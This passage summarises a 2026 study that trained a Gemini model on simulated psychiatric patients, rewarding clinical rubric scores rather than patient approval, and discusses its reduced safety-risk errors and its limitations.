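*Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for the other half of the method, training the agent. The researchers trained a Gemini model to interview simulated psychiatric patients and rewarded it for safety, communication and diagnostic accuracy, as scored by a clinical rubric, rather than for the patient's approval.

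They then tested the agent on 256 difficult simulated patients, designed from lists of risks and skills that expert panels had agreed on. The untrained model underestimated the urgency of acute safety risks in 30.5% of cases, and the trained agent did so in 12.9%. The rate of missed warning signs fell from 10.9% to 6.2%. Some of the benefit carried over to interviews with people. Psychiatrists played patients in 60 pairs of interviews, and independent psychiatrists scored the trained agent higher in 76.7% of the pairs.

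The trained agent also interviewed the psychiatrists for much longer, with a median of 60 messages compared with 8 for the untrained model. Some of the improvement may come from asking more questions, which a person in crisis might not stay to answer. The difficult patients were also a fixed set, not chosen by searching for the trained agent's weaknesses. Schmidgall and colleagues show that training on a clinical standard can reduce dangerous mistakes, but a patient model optimised against this agent might still raise the rate well above 12.9%.
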